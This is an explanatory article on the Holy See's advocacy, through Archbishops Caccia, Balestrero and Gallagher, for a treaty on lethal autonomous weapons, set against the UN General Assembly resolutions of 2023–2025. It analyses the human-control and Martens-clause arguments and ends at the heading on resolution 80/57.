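# Archbishop Gabriele Caccia and the UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, 2023–2025

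## The Holy See at the UN and the two-tier approach before the first resolution

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Between 2023 and 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted three resolutions on such weapons, beginning with resolution 78/241 in December 2023. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and many governments, the UN Secretary-General and several humanitarian organisations wanted a legally binding instrument by 2026, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, also wanted one, but its representative in New York, Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, had no vote on any of the three resolutions.

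Most supporters of a treaty have come to favor a "two-tier approach", which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Holy See's position is harder to classify, because for years its diplomats called both for a ban and for human supervision of weapon systems in general, which is closer to regulation.

### An observer in New York, a party in Geneva

Under international law, the Holy See is a sovereign entity distinct from Vatican City, the small territory it governs. It exchanges ambassadors and joins treaties but is not a UN member. It became a Permanent Observer State on 6 April 1964, according to the preamble to General Assembly resolution 58/314, reproduced in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*.

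That resolution, adopted in July 2004, gave the Holy See standing rights in the Assembly after forty years of participating by custom. It may speak in the general debate, the yearly round of speeches by national leaders, and reply to other speakers, according to UN News' *Resolution expands participation of Holy See in UN*. It no longer needs permission to join a debate, and it may circulate documents and raise points of order, according to Independent Catholic News' *Holy See role at UN strengthened*. It may not vote or put forward candidates, and it may co-sponsor only drafts that refer to the Holy See itself. Caccia's mission could therefore argue about autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the Assembly committee on disarmament, but could not co-sponsor a draft on them.

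In Geneva, by contrast, the Holy See is a full party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of the early 1980s that restricts particular kinds of arms. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. As Bruun recounts in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the talks since 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so the Holy See has the same formal power to block decisions as the United States or Russia, but that power is of little use to a delegation that wants a new treaty.

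When the CCW's review conference met in December 2021, the expert group had just failed to agree on a way forward. *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) attributes this to resistance from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia. Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022* reports that the conference gave the group ten more days of meetings in 2022 to work on possible measures, again by consensus. In principle, the parties to the Convention can bypass the group. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaigning organisations, points to Article 8, under which a majority of the parties (65 or more) can bring about a negotiating conference open to all states.

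### Who speaks for the Holy See

Pope Francis appointed Caccia as Permanent Observer in New York, a post roughly equivalent to ambassador, on 16 November 2019, as the Holy See Mission announced at the time. Caccia, a priest from Milan, had been nuncio (papal ambassador) to the Philippines. He held the New York post through all three resolutions and left in March 2026, when the pope made him nuncio to the United States, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2026).

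Archbishop Ettore Balestrero has represented the Holy See at the UN in Geneva since 2023 and speaks for it in the expert group. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, addresses the Assembly when heads of government gather in September. Delegates in Geneva argue over the terms of a draft text, so the Holy See's statements there are a better guide than a general speech to what it would put in a treaty.

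### Autonomous weapons, human control and the Martens clause

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The working definition above follows the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict. Its October 2025 wording, which appears in the ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), depends on what happens after someone switches the weapon on. In an older and longer ICRC version, given in The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official*, selecting covers searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, and attacking covers any use of force against the target.

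The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A land mine qualifies because the person who steps on it sets it off, and no one decides at that moment to kill that person. An ordinary military drone does not qualify, because a remote pilot chooses the target. The definition therefore covers weapons that armed forces have used for decades, some with little controversy, which is a large part of why many states want a second tier of rules rather than a single ban on everything it covers.

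Autonomous weapons may lack what is usually called "meaningful human control", which means enough human knowledge, judgment and power to intervene for a person to be answerable for a use of force. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that preserves such control and prohibits weapons without it. How much control is enough remains open. When the chair of the expert group wrote "appropriate control" and "human judgement" into a draft, Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, welcomed both phrases but asked for more clarity about what they meant. The Holy See prefers the word "supervision", which may be weaker, because a person can supervise a machine by watching it and being ready to switch it off.

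The Holy See bases its legal argument on the Martens clause, named after Friedrich Martens, the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. The clause, which reappears in the preamble of the CCW, says that where no specific treaty rule applies, people remain under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the absence of a ban does not settle whether they are lawful. If letting a machine choose whom to kill offends the public conscience, that objection has some legal weight.

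In Geneva in August 2021, the Holy See invoked humanity and public conscience, the terms of the Martens clause. Russia's delegate at the same talks, quoted in The National (2021), called it "absolutely absurd" to require machines to comply with principles and social consciousness, but the clause binds states, not their equipment. The delegate argued more persuasively that existing law is adequate because the officers who define the task and give the orders are responsible for what the weapon does. That argument depends on whether an officer who cannot foresee which person the weapon will attack can be responsible in more than name. The Holy See's case has a difficulty too, because lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause can prohibit a weapon or only help to interpret other rules. *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, by the legal scholar Diego Mauri, uses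 the clause to test the Holy See's case.

### The 2021 working paper

The Holy See's concern with these weapons grew out of an earlier concern with drones. In 2013 Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then its representative in Geneva, warned that automated systems cannot make moral judgments over life and death. A year later he added an argument about proliferation. He said small states and armed groups could probably not develop complex autonomous weapons themselves, but would not find it very hard to copy them once larger states had developed them. *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, published by the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales (CBCEW), collects these statements.

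By 2018 the Holy See was calling for a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons. LiCAS News' *Holy See among 30 states wanting to ban killer robots* reports that Human Rights Watch later reviewed the views of 97 states and counted the Holy See among 30 that sought a ban. In August 2021 its Geneva mission gave the example of swarms of small "kamikaze" drones over a city. In a statement quoted by the Catholic Review, the mission argued that without direct supervision such weapons could misidentify their targets through some undetected bias. According to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican*, the mission thought this could happen because the weapons learn for themselves from a limited set of examples.

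The fullest statement of the position from these years is a working paper for the December 2021 review conference, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, dated 20 December 2021. Its central demand is for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human supervision over weapon systems". Monsignor John Putzer, then in charge of the Geneva mission, explained the three adjectives to the conference, and the English and Welsh bishops later gave their own interpretation.

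*Adequate* supervision is needed to preserve ethical principles and comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The bishops read this as requiring a human operator, arguing that applying the law takes an understanding of context and nuance that no algorithm can acquire.

*Meaningful* supervision is less clear. Putzer took it to imply that the human person must guide the research, development and use of weapons even where no specific rule exists, citing the Martens clause. In the bishops' version, a human must have input at each of those stages. A state could meet that standard with a review procedure, but Putzer's principle requires more and would be much harder to write into a treaty.

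According to Zengarini's report of Putzer's speech, *consistent* supervision means that a weapon must never be able to go against the main aim or outcome set by its commanders. This is the closest of the three to a design rule. It would exclude a weapon that could revise its own mission, and perhaps any weapon that keeps learning after release, if no one can predict what it will treat as a target.

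The Holy See's argument is primarily moral, with legal grounds second. In the paper, the Holy See held that a weapons system cannot truly "think, feel, decide or be accountable" for its actions. Putzer told the conference that only humans can see the results of what they do and understand the connection between cause and effect. The bishops concede that autonomous weapons might be more precise and kill fewer civilians, and that a machine feels neither fear nor vengeance, but they answer that these advantages do not override the need for supervision. Their answer rests on the view that a decision to kill needs a person who can be compassionate and held to account, even if that person sometimes does worse than the machine. It will not persuade someone who thinks the number of civilian deaths should decide the question.

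In the bishops' account, these demands are requirements that implicitly ban any weapon unable to meet them, without listing specific weapons. The Holy See wanted states to agree to a moratorium on developing and using LAWS until they negotiated a treaty. It also proposed an international organisation for artificial intelligence to help states share the technology for peaceful purposes.

### The New Agenda for Peace and the two tiers

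In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres published *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief on international security. He recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument". It would ban lethal autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight" and that no one could use lawfully under international humanitarian law, and it would "regulate all other types of autonomous weapons systems". Stop Killer Robots welcomed the recommendation. In October Guterres and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the call for prohibitions and restrictions by 2026 (UN News, 2023).

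A drone that soldiers release over a town to hunt for people who look like fighters belongs in the prohibited tier. It has no data link, so after launch no one can see what it detects or call it off. It has to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, and a fighter who is still fighting from one who is wounded or trying to surrender.

A warship's last defence against missiles may be a radar-guided gun that fires by itself, because an incoming missile leaves the crew only seconds to react. The gun selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so it too meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. But it falls in the regulated tier because its targets are missiles, the crew turns it on when they expect an attack, and a sailor can turn it off. The rules might limit where and for how long the crew may leave it on automatic, and require someone to watch for passing airliners.

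Beyond the easy cases, proposals differ on which weapons to prohibit. Guterres joined his two conditions with "and". Read strictly, his ban covers only weapons that both lack human control and cannot be used lawfully, and a defender of the hunting drone could say that it would be lawful in a desert with no civilians for miles. A text from PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, rules out that defence by treating the two conditions as one, since it says fully autonomous weapons without meaningful human control can never comply with the law. The ICRC (2026) would instead prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target humans directly, which covers the drone both in the desert and over the town.

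The English and Welsh bishops wrote that Guterres's recommendation echoed the Church's call, which is fair on human oversight and the need for a treaty. The Holy See's three adjectives would also separate the two weapons in the same way, since the drone immediately fails on adequate supervision and the ship's gun could pass with an attentive crew. But the adjectives set one standard for all weapon systems, without separate rules for those that pass. The moratorium matches the recommendation even less closely. If LAWS means everything in the ICRC's definition, a halt to their use would also cover the ship's gun. If it means only weapons beyond human control, as Zengarini assumed when reporting on the 2021 speech, the gun could stay in use.

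Gallagher made both demands to the Assembly on 26 September 2023, three months before the first resolution. He asked for a pause long enough to negotiate an agreement and for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems", according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023).

The Holy See's two-tier language came only in the following year, in Geneva. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reports that Balestrero urged talks on both prohibition and regulation in March 2024. That August he went further and backed the chair's method of identifying systems "wholly or partially incompatible" with humanitarian law and setting "prohibitions and restrictions accordingly", which is very close to the two-tier approach. In the same speech he quoted Pope Francis, who had asked G7 leaders that June to reconsider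 lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use".

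## The first resolution and the Secretary-General's consultation, 2023–2024

In his speech to the General Assembly on 26 September 2023, Gallagher asked for a moratorium and a treaty "governing" LAWS. Such a treaty need not ban them all. He also said that any use of them should comply with international humanitarian law, which implies that some uses could comply. His text, *Statement by His Excellency Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher* (2023), contains no call for a ban and no deadline.

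In one passage, however, Gallagher extended to autonomous weapons a remark Pope Francis had made about digital tools in general, that it is not acceptable to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm. Taken literally, the remark would prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, leaving none to regulate.

### The mission's statements of October 2023

Caccia spoke for the Holy See in the First Committee's general debate on 11 October 2023. He argued that deadly weapons must stay in human hands because only humans have the individual conscience needed to keep their use within humanitarian law. He called giving machines the capacity to maim and kill autonomously "not only legally questionable, but also morally abhorrent", and he welcomed the Secretary-General's recommendation of a treaty by 2026. These remarks appear in the full text published by the Holy See's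 mission in New York, *Statement at the General Debate of the First Committee* (2023). The UN's meeting summary, *Amid the Paucity of Hope, We Need the Audacity of Peace*, names Caccia as the speaker but covers only his remarks on war and nuclear weapons.

The mission returned to the subject on 24 October, in the committee's debate on conventional weapons. The Holy See's *Statement at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2023) does not name the speaker. It has two sentences on autonomous weapons, between a passage on small arms and one on explosive weapons in towns. The mission supports negotiations on a treaty by 2026 and urges all states to refrain from developing such weapons in the meantime, because the weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects" and "violate the dictates of public conscience", a phrase from the Martens clause.

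On both days the mission quoted the recommendation in *A New Agenda for Peace* only as far as the words "without human control or oversight". It left out Guterres's second condition, about humanitarian law, so its ban would clearly cover even the hunting drone in the desert. It also left out his proposal to regulate all other autonomous weapons. The mission may well have supported the whole recommendation and shortened it to fit a brief speech, but delegates heard only a request for a prohibition.

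The request for restraint was also narrower than Gallagher's moratorium. "Such weapons" refers only to weapons without human control, so a warship could keep its automatic gun. And the mission asked states not to develop the weapons, but did not mention the use of any they already had.

### Resolution 78/241

Austria introduced the draft resolution with a cross-regional group of 43 co-sponsors, according to *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), a survey by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots. On 1 November 2023, 164 states voted for it in the First Committee. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

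The resolution, published as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), is two pages long. In the preamble, the Assembly first affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. It recognises that new technologies hold great promise and could help protect civilians "in certain circumstances". It then notes the "serious challenges and concerns" that artificial intelligence and autonomy raise in the military domain, and the dangers of an arms race, of a lower threshold for conflict, and of proliferation, including to armed groups.

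The other five paragraphs of the preamble are mostly acknowledgements. The Assembly welcomes the expert group's work in Geneva and notes a 2022 Human Rights Council resolution on military technology. It acknowledges four conferences held in 2023 in the Netherlands, Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago. It also acknowledges the contributions of the ICRC, civil society, academia and industry, and recognises the Secretary-General's efforts on the subject within the New Agenda for Peace.

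Four operative paragraphs follow, in which the Assembly:

1. stresses the urgent need to address the concerns, "in particular" through the expert group;
2. asks the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states, including on "the role of humans in the use of force", and to report to the next session;
3. asks him to invite the views of international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry;
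4. puts LAWS on the provisional agenda of the next session.

The resolution does not mention two tiers, a treaty, a moratorium or 2026, and the phrase "prohibitions or restrictions" appears only in the CCW's full title. The Assembly recognised the Secretary-General's efforts but did not repeat his recommendations. The last paragraph, which created a new agenda item, was probably the most useful to the mission. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that the item gave states a platform for action in a forum open to every UN member, and the Holy See could speak there too.

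The resolution was broad enough to attract governments that disagreed on much else. Because it called for a consultation, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea could all vote in favour, although Automated Decision Research lists all five as not supporting negotiations on a treaty. According to the UN General Assembly's roll-call, Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it, and China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were among those that abstained. The drop from 164 votes in favour to 152 in December does not show that support had weakened, because 26 members did not vote. Fiji, Malawi and Sierra Leone were among them, and all three later asked for a treaty.

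One delegation still objected that the draft was "one-sidedly and unjustifiably focused" on risks, according to the United Nations' verbatim record of the First Committee. The complaint is overstated, given the Assembly's language in the preamble about protecting civilians.

### The Holy See and the consultation

On 1 February 2024 the UN's disarmament office wrote to all member and observer states asking for their views. The only two observer states are the Holy See and the State of Palestine. The Holy See's lack of a vote made no difference to the consultation, because the office was collecting arguments.

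There is no sign that the Holy See replied. The Secretary-General's report to the Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (A/79/88, 2024), has an annex with the replies that arrived by 25 May 2024. Its contents list includes Palestine but not the Holy See. The disarmament office put later replies on its website. The August 2024 overview by Automated Decision Research covers several of these, including replies from Bosnia and Herzegovina and from Trinidad and Tobago, but none from the Holy See. The overview leaves out a late reply from Lebanon that still needed translating and a document from Kazakhstan about a different resolution. Anything the Holy See sent after August would have come too late to affect the report.

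One of its main demands, that states declare a moratorium on developing LAWS until they adopt an instrument, still appears as a suggestion in the summary of states' views. The summary does not attribute suggestions to particular states, but it draws only on the replies received, so another government must have made this one.

The report came out on 6 August 2024 and summarised the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations (Klare and Liang, 2024, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*). Automated Decision Research counted 58 replies from states, groups of states and intergovernmental organisations, 49 of them from individual states. The figure of 73 probably counts each government in a joint reply separately, such as the 22 Ibero-American countries that replied together.

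### Balestrero in Geneva, March and August 2024

While the disarmament office gathered replies, the Holy See argued its position to the expert group. In March 2024, Balestrero called for strict ethical oversight of the weapons and said that humans must remain in control of decisions, Merlo reported.

He spoke to the group again on 26 August. Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban* (2024) reports that he considered a binding instrument of the utmost urgency and wanted an immediate moratorium on development and use. The mission in New York had asked for restraint only in development. Catholic News Agency's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (2024) quotes the principle behind the demand: "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

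In the same speech, Balestrero backed the chair's mix of prohibitions and restrictions, though that principle sounds like a case for a total ban. The two positions are compatible if the prohibitions cover every weapon that chooses human targets. The restrictions could then cover weapons such as a ship's gun that fires only at missiles. This is close to the ICRC's proposal, though the Holy See did not put it in those terms.

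The Holy See also defended its appeal to public conscience in a Geneva statement from after April 2024, apparently the same speech. It cited a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that April, and similar conferences, as signs of an "ever-growing 'conscience publique'" that states could not ignore. It added that human dignity depends on proper human control over the choices of artificial intelligence programs.

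### Human control and ethics in the Secretary-General's report

Many of the states that replied wanted to keep human control over the use of force, and several wanted it throughout a weapon's life, especially during use. According to the United Nations report, they thought this requires that people have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law, and that they can exercise the judgment humanitarian law demands. People must also be able to limit the weapon's tasks and targets, and the duration, area and scale of its use, and be able to change its mission, interrupt it or switch it off. Several states added that human input is not enough if it has no real effect on how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

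This list is more specific than the Holy See's "adequate, meaningful and consistent" supervision, but it may be less demanding in one respect, because it does not include human approval of each attack. The report mentions such approval later, as one of several possible regulations. A commander who set a narrow area and a short running time, and kept a working off switch, might satisfy the list while the weapon chose its own targets.

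Some governments rejected the concept of human control. According to Automated Decision Research's summaries, Australia found no express requirement in humanitarian law for a weapon to be under human control, and the United States thought a focus on "control" would obscure the real difficulties. Russia considered "meaningful human control" irrelevant to international law, but accepted that operators should be able to change a weapon's mode of operation or deactivate it. Brazil argued that the requirement is implicit in the existing rules, since a commander has to distinguish civilians from fighters and weigh the harm an attack will do. Of the 58 replies, 36 supported some standard of human control.

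On ethics, several states worried about machine processes replacing human judgment. They thought machines lack empathy, compassion and moral reasoning, and that it is unethical to let a machine decide to take a human life. Several also feared the weapons would dehumanise the people they target. The Holy See shares these concerns, so its case was well represented even though it did not submit a reply. But several states thought the most effective way to address ethical concerns was to apply humanitarian law properly. The report also records the view that autonomous weapons may have legitimate military benefits, including better protection of civilians.

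### Support for two tiers

The report on the consultation records that "many" states supported the two-tier approach of prohibiting weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law and regulating the others. Many also wanted to prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control. The report presents these as two separate categories, so a weapon in either one would be illegal, whereas Guterres had joined the two conditions with "and", which could be read as prohibiting only weapons that meet both. Several states also wanted to prohibit weapons designed to target humans directly.

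For the regulated tier, states proposed measures that would suit the ship's gun: restricting its targets to military objects, limiting where and for how long it may operate, and capping the number of engagements. Several states argued that some automatic air and missile defences of this kind should not count as LAWS at all, because they are defensive, follow predictable rules and have been in use for decades without legal controversy. If states adopted that definition, a moratorium on LAWS could exempt them, which would remove one of the main practical objections to the Holy See's demand.

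Some states supported the two-tier approach without calling for a treaty. Finland said that the instrument could be politically or legally binding, and Sweden took no position on treaty negotiations. Of the 58 replies, Automated Decision Research found that 47 favoured some form of prohibition or regulation and 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument. The Holy See, by contrast, had insisted on a treaty in New York but mentioned only one of the tiers.

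In his own conclusions at the end of the report, Guterres found "widespread recognition" that human control is essential. This fairly describes the majority view but omits the objections from the United States, Russia and Australia. He called machines that can choose to kill people "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", wrote that international law should ban them, and repeated his two-tier proposal for a treaty by 2026. He urged the parties to the CCW to fulfil the expert group's mandate as soon as possible, encouraged the Assembly to keep considering the matter, and suggested informal consultations among states.

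In his two paragraphs, Guterres condemned the weapons in absolute terms but also proposed a regulated tier, so the strong language in the mission's October statements does not show that it opposed regulation. The mission left out the regulated tier, however, so its statements do not show that it supported regulation either.

### Can a machine's lack of responsibility justify a ban?

Hardly anyone disputes the first of the mission's two reasons, that a weapon can never be a morally responsible subject. States told the Secretary-General that people remain responsible for the effects of weapons and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines. Japan, which does not support treaty negotiations, agrees. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records one delegate telling the First Committee that human responsibility for lethal force must be preserved whatever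 the type of weapon.

The Holy See's premise that an autonomous weapon is not a morally responsible subject is not enough to justify a ban, because the same is true of a rifle. The Holy See must also show that when a machine selects the target, no responsible person has made the decision to kill. The doctrine of command responsibility, which several states stressed in their replies, suggests otherwise, because it makes commanders accountable for all uses of force under their command, whether by a soldier or a machine.

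The report also includes the view that people can be accountable only if they can predict and explain what the weapon will do. If that is right, the argument from responsibility supports two tiers of rules. States would ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and limit the targets, area and running time of the rest enough for a commander to answer for the results. For the Holy See's argument to support a ban on every weapon that selects human targets, responsibility must require a person to choose each of those targets. Balestrero's principle that no machine should choose to take a life implies this, but the October statement contains no argument for it.

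A harder objection is that autonomous weapons may spare civilians, because it sets lives against a principle. Israel argued in its reply that these weapons can serve humanitarian considerations and help to uphold the law. The benefits listed in the report include greater precision and fewer errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state or "moral, religious and ethical predisposition". Caccia had told the First Committee that individual conscience keeps the use of weapons lawful. A soldier's refusal to fire out of conviction could therefore count as either an error or a safeguard, depending on the view taken.

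The report gives no evidence of how large these benefits would be, and some of them do not depend on removing human control. A person can approve the target of a very precise missile. A system could check a target that a soldier has chosen and block fire on an ambulance, which would prevent some errors while leaving the decision to kill with the soldier. The objection is therefore stronger against a ban on all LAWS than against the ban the mission requested in October, on weapons without human control. It would still be a reason against that narrower ban if a weapon acting alone would kill fewer civilians than any supervised alternative.

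### Existing law and the public conscience

The United Kingdom sees no gap in how humanitarian law applies to autonomy in weapons, and on that view, armed forces that follow the law have already dealt with the ethical concerns. If machines turn out to be capable of following the law, this answers Caccia's claim that only humans can keep the use of weapons lawful, but not the argument from moral responsibility. An enemy soldier asleep in a barracks is normally a lawful target. A machine that found and killed that soldier, with no civilians nearby, might break no rule about whom to attack or how much harm to cause, but the Holy See would still object that no person had chosen to kill the soldier.

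The appeal to public conscience answers the existing-law objection differently, because the Martens clause is itself part of existing law. Several states told the Secretary-General that using LAWS without human control would probably violate the clause. If they are right, applying the law properly would rule these weapons out, and a treaty would confirm an existing prohibition. This argument depends on whether the clause can prohibit a weapon on its own, which is disputed.

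The Holy See's argument also depends on what the public conscience is, and its evidence for that is thin. A conference on the dangers of autonomous weapons mostly attracts people who already worry about them. By August 2024, 32 states had endorsed the Vienna conference chair's summary, which called for an international instrument to regulate the weapons. The 152 votes for the Assembly's resolution show much broader concern, but the resolution did not condemn anything. The narrower moral claim that machines should not target people had less explicit support, with 12 of the 58 replies mentioning a need to prohibit weapons designed or used for that purpose. Because governments are an imperfect guide to public opinion, these figures do not refute the Holy See's argument, but they also do not establish the consensus it needs.

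## The second and third resolutions, October 2024 to December 2025

In October 2024, two months after the Secretary-General's report came out, the Holy See's mission in New York made two more statements to the First Committee. In the general debate, it called for international norms to ensure that lethal autonomous weapons are "controlled solely by humans", whose individual conscience can keep the use of these weapons within humanitarian law.

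Taken literally, the phrase is a contradiction, because a weapon that only humans control does not select its own targets and so is not a LAWS. The mission may have meant that no such weapon should exist, or that people should set the weapon's task and limits and answer for the results, even if the weapon makes the final selection. The rest of the sentence fits the second reading better, since the mission spoke of "norms governing these technologies" and of keeping "their use" lawful, which would be unnecessary if the weapons were banned. That comes close to asking for regulation, but on the treaty itself the mission welcomed only a prohibition, by 2026, of weapons that operate without human control or supervision.

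In the debate on conventional weapons, the Holy See repeated most of what it had said a year earlier. It supported the same prohibition, asked states not to develop the weapons in the meantime, and gave the same two reasons, about moral responsibility and public conscience. Neither statement mentioned the August report, in which Guterres had again proposed both tiers, or the draft resolution the committee was about to vote on.

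### Resolution 79/62

Austria put that draft forward with 27 co-sponsors. The committee approved it on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/62 on 2 December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The United Nations roll-call shows that Mali went from opposing in 2023 to supporting, and India from opposing to abstaining. China, Iran, Israel, Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained. The United States voted in favour.

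The resolution convened two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025 to discuss the Secretary-General's report, especially any proposals in it that the expert group in Geneva had not examined in detail. It did not open treaty negotiations, which a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian foreign ministry's director of disarmament, regretted that the text allowed only two days and did not focus more explicitly on regulation. Observer states could participate fully in the consultations, so the Holy See had the same right to speak as any member.

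### The consultations of May 2025

Ninety-six states attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. The Holy See spoke in the session on humanitarian considerations on the first day and in the session on ethics on the second. It did not speak in the sessions on law, security or technology, according to the speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

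The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page for the meeting carries texts from several other speakers but neither of the Holy See's speeches. The Holy See Mission (2025) also left the consultations out of its May newsletter. The only remaining evidence is the Holy See's choice of sessions, which is consistent with its having always argued mainly on moral grounds and secondarily on legal ones.

The appeal to public conscience is partly a legal argument, and Russia had attacked it directly. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), explaining the vote against resolution 79/62, denied that the principles of humanity and the demands of public conscience are enough on their own to justify banning or restricting a type of weapon. Russia spoke in the legal session in May, but the Holy See stayed out of that session and missed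 the chance to reply there.

China, India, Israel and the United States spoke only at the first morning's briefing about the expert group, and Russia spoke only there and in the session on law, so none of them answered the moral case in the ethics session. Russia later complained that the consultations were a limited number of states repeating familiar positions, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The complaint has some basis, since only nine or ten governments spoke in each of the legal, humanitarian and ethical sessions, but this was partly because of the sceptics' own silence.

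### The Holy See's statements of 2025

Nine days after the consultations, Caccia addressed a Security Council debate on protecting civilians. In the text published by the Holy See (2025), dated 22 May, he strongly supported a treaty "prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by 2026". Earlier statements had asked for a ban on systems that function without human control, but he left out that qualification. He added that keeping life-and-death decisions under "meaningful human control" is a moral responsibility as well as a matter of legal accountability.

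The Holy See made its next statement on 25 September, in a Security Council debate on artificial intelligence. Holy See (2025) does not name the speaker, but it was probably Gallagher, who had also spoken for the Holy See in New York in September 2023. He asked for an immediate moratorium on developing or using LAWS and for a treaty "to ensure that decisions over life and death remain under meaningful human control". Unlike the previous statement, this one did not specify a ban or mention 2026. Such a treaty could have two tiers, prohibiting weapons that nobody can control and setting rules that keep people in control of the rest. He also said that technology which replaces human judgment in matters of life and death crosses "inviolable boundaries", which suggests that at least part of the treaty would have to be a ban.

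Caccia returned to the subject of prohibition in the First Committee's general debate on 17 October. He described LAWS as weapons "which operate without meaningful human control" and said that they break every kind of limit, above all the ethical one. He urged all member states to support the Secretary-General's call for a treaty "prohibiting such weapons by 2026" (Caccia, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia*).

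The wording implies that all LAWS lack human control. As with the moratorium, it is unclear whether the ban would cover a warship's automatic gun, which a government would need to know when drafting a treaty.

A week later, on 24 October, the mission called for the prohibition "by next year". LiCAS News' *Holy See* identifies Caccia as the speaker. He said that in the meantime all states "must refrain from developing or employing" the weapons. In 2023 and 2024 the mission had asked the committee only for restraint in development. Its request now matched the wider moratorium that Gallagher and Balestrero had already been requesting.

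### The comparison with landmines

Caccia also made a new argument in his statement of 24 October. He called it a grave concern that several countries were withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. He argued that mines are incompatible with the principles of humanity and international law because anyone, "especially innocent civilians", can set them off by accident (Holy See, 2025). He said that "the same concern applies" to any weapon that people do not meaningfully control and oversee.

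Nobody chooses the particular person a mine or a hunting drone kills. This similarity is important because it is the reason a mine already counts as autonomous under the ICRC's definition.

The comparison also gives the Holy See a better reply to two objections than it had in 2023. The first is that its case rests on a view of moral agency that others need not share. Even someone who only counts casualties can accept the harm mines do to civilians as a reason for a ban. The second is that existing humanitarian law is enough. That law already required armies to distinguish civilians from fighters when most states decided that mines needed their own treaty.

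But an anti-personnel mine is indiscriminate because it cannot tell a soldier from a child. A drone with a camera and recognition software is designed to tell them apart, and how well it does so is an empirical question. Caccia's concern about mines would apply in full if the drone did this badly, but the concern about accidental victims would mostly disappear if it did better than a frightened soldier. The Holy See would then have to rely on its older argument that no machine should choose to take a life. The analogy therefore supports a ban on weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, which is narrower than the ban Caccia asked for.

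Mines and drones also differ in how long they stay dangerous. Much of the harm from mines comes after a war, when people return to their fields, whereas a drone runs out of fuel and a commander can limit how long it flies. In other respects the drone may be worse. People can map a minefield and fence it off, because a mine stays where a soldier buried it and does the same thing every time. But a drone searches for people, and if its software was trained on examples, even its makers may not know what it will mistake for a fighter.

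Caccia did not mention that the law on mines also has two parts. The Ottawa Convention bans mines that a person sets off by presence or contact. It does not ban mines designed for vehicles, or those that a soldier fires by hand after seeing the target. A protocol to the CCW regulates mines more generally and binds some states that reject the ban. One of them, Pakistan, told the First Committee in November 2025 that it needs mines to guard long borders without natural obstacles (United Nations, *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting*, 2025). India (2025) follows the same protocol and also defends mines as having a legitimate defensive role.

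If states treated autonomous weapons as they treated landmines, they would ban the ones that attack people without a human decision and regulate others, such as the ship's gun. The landmine precedent therefore supports a two-tier approach more than the single prohibition that Caccia drew from it.

### Resolution 80/57

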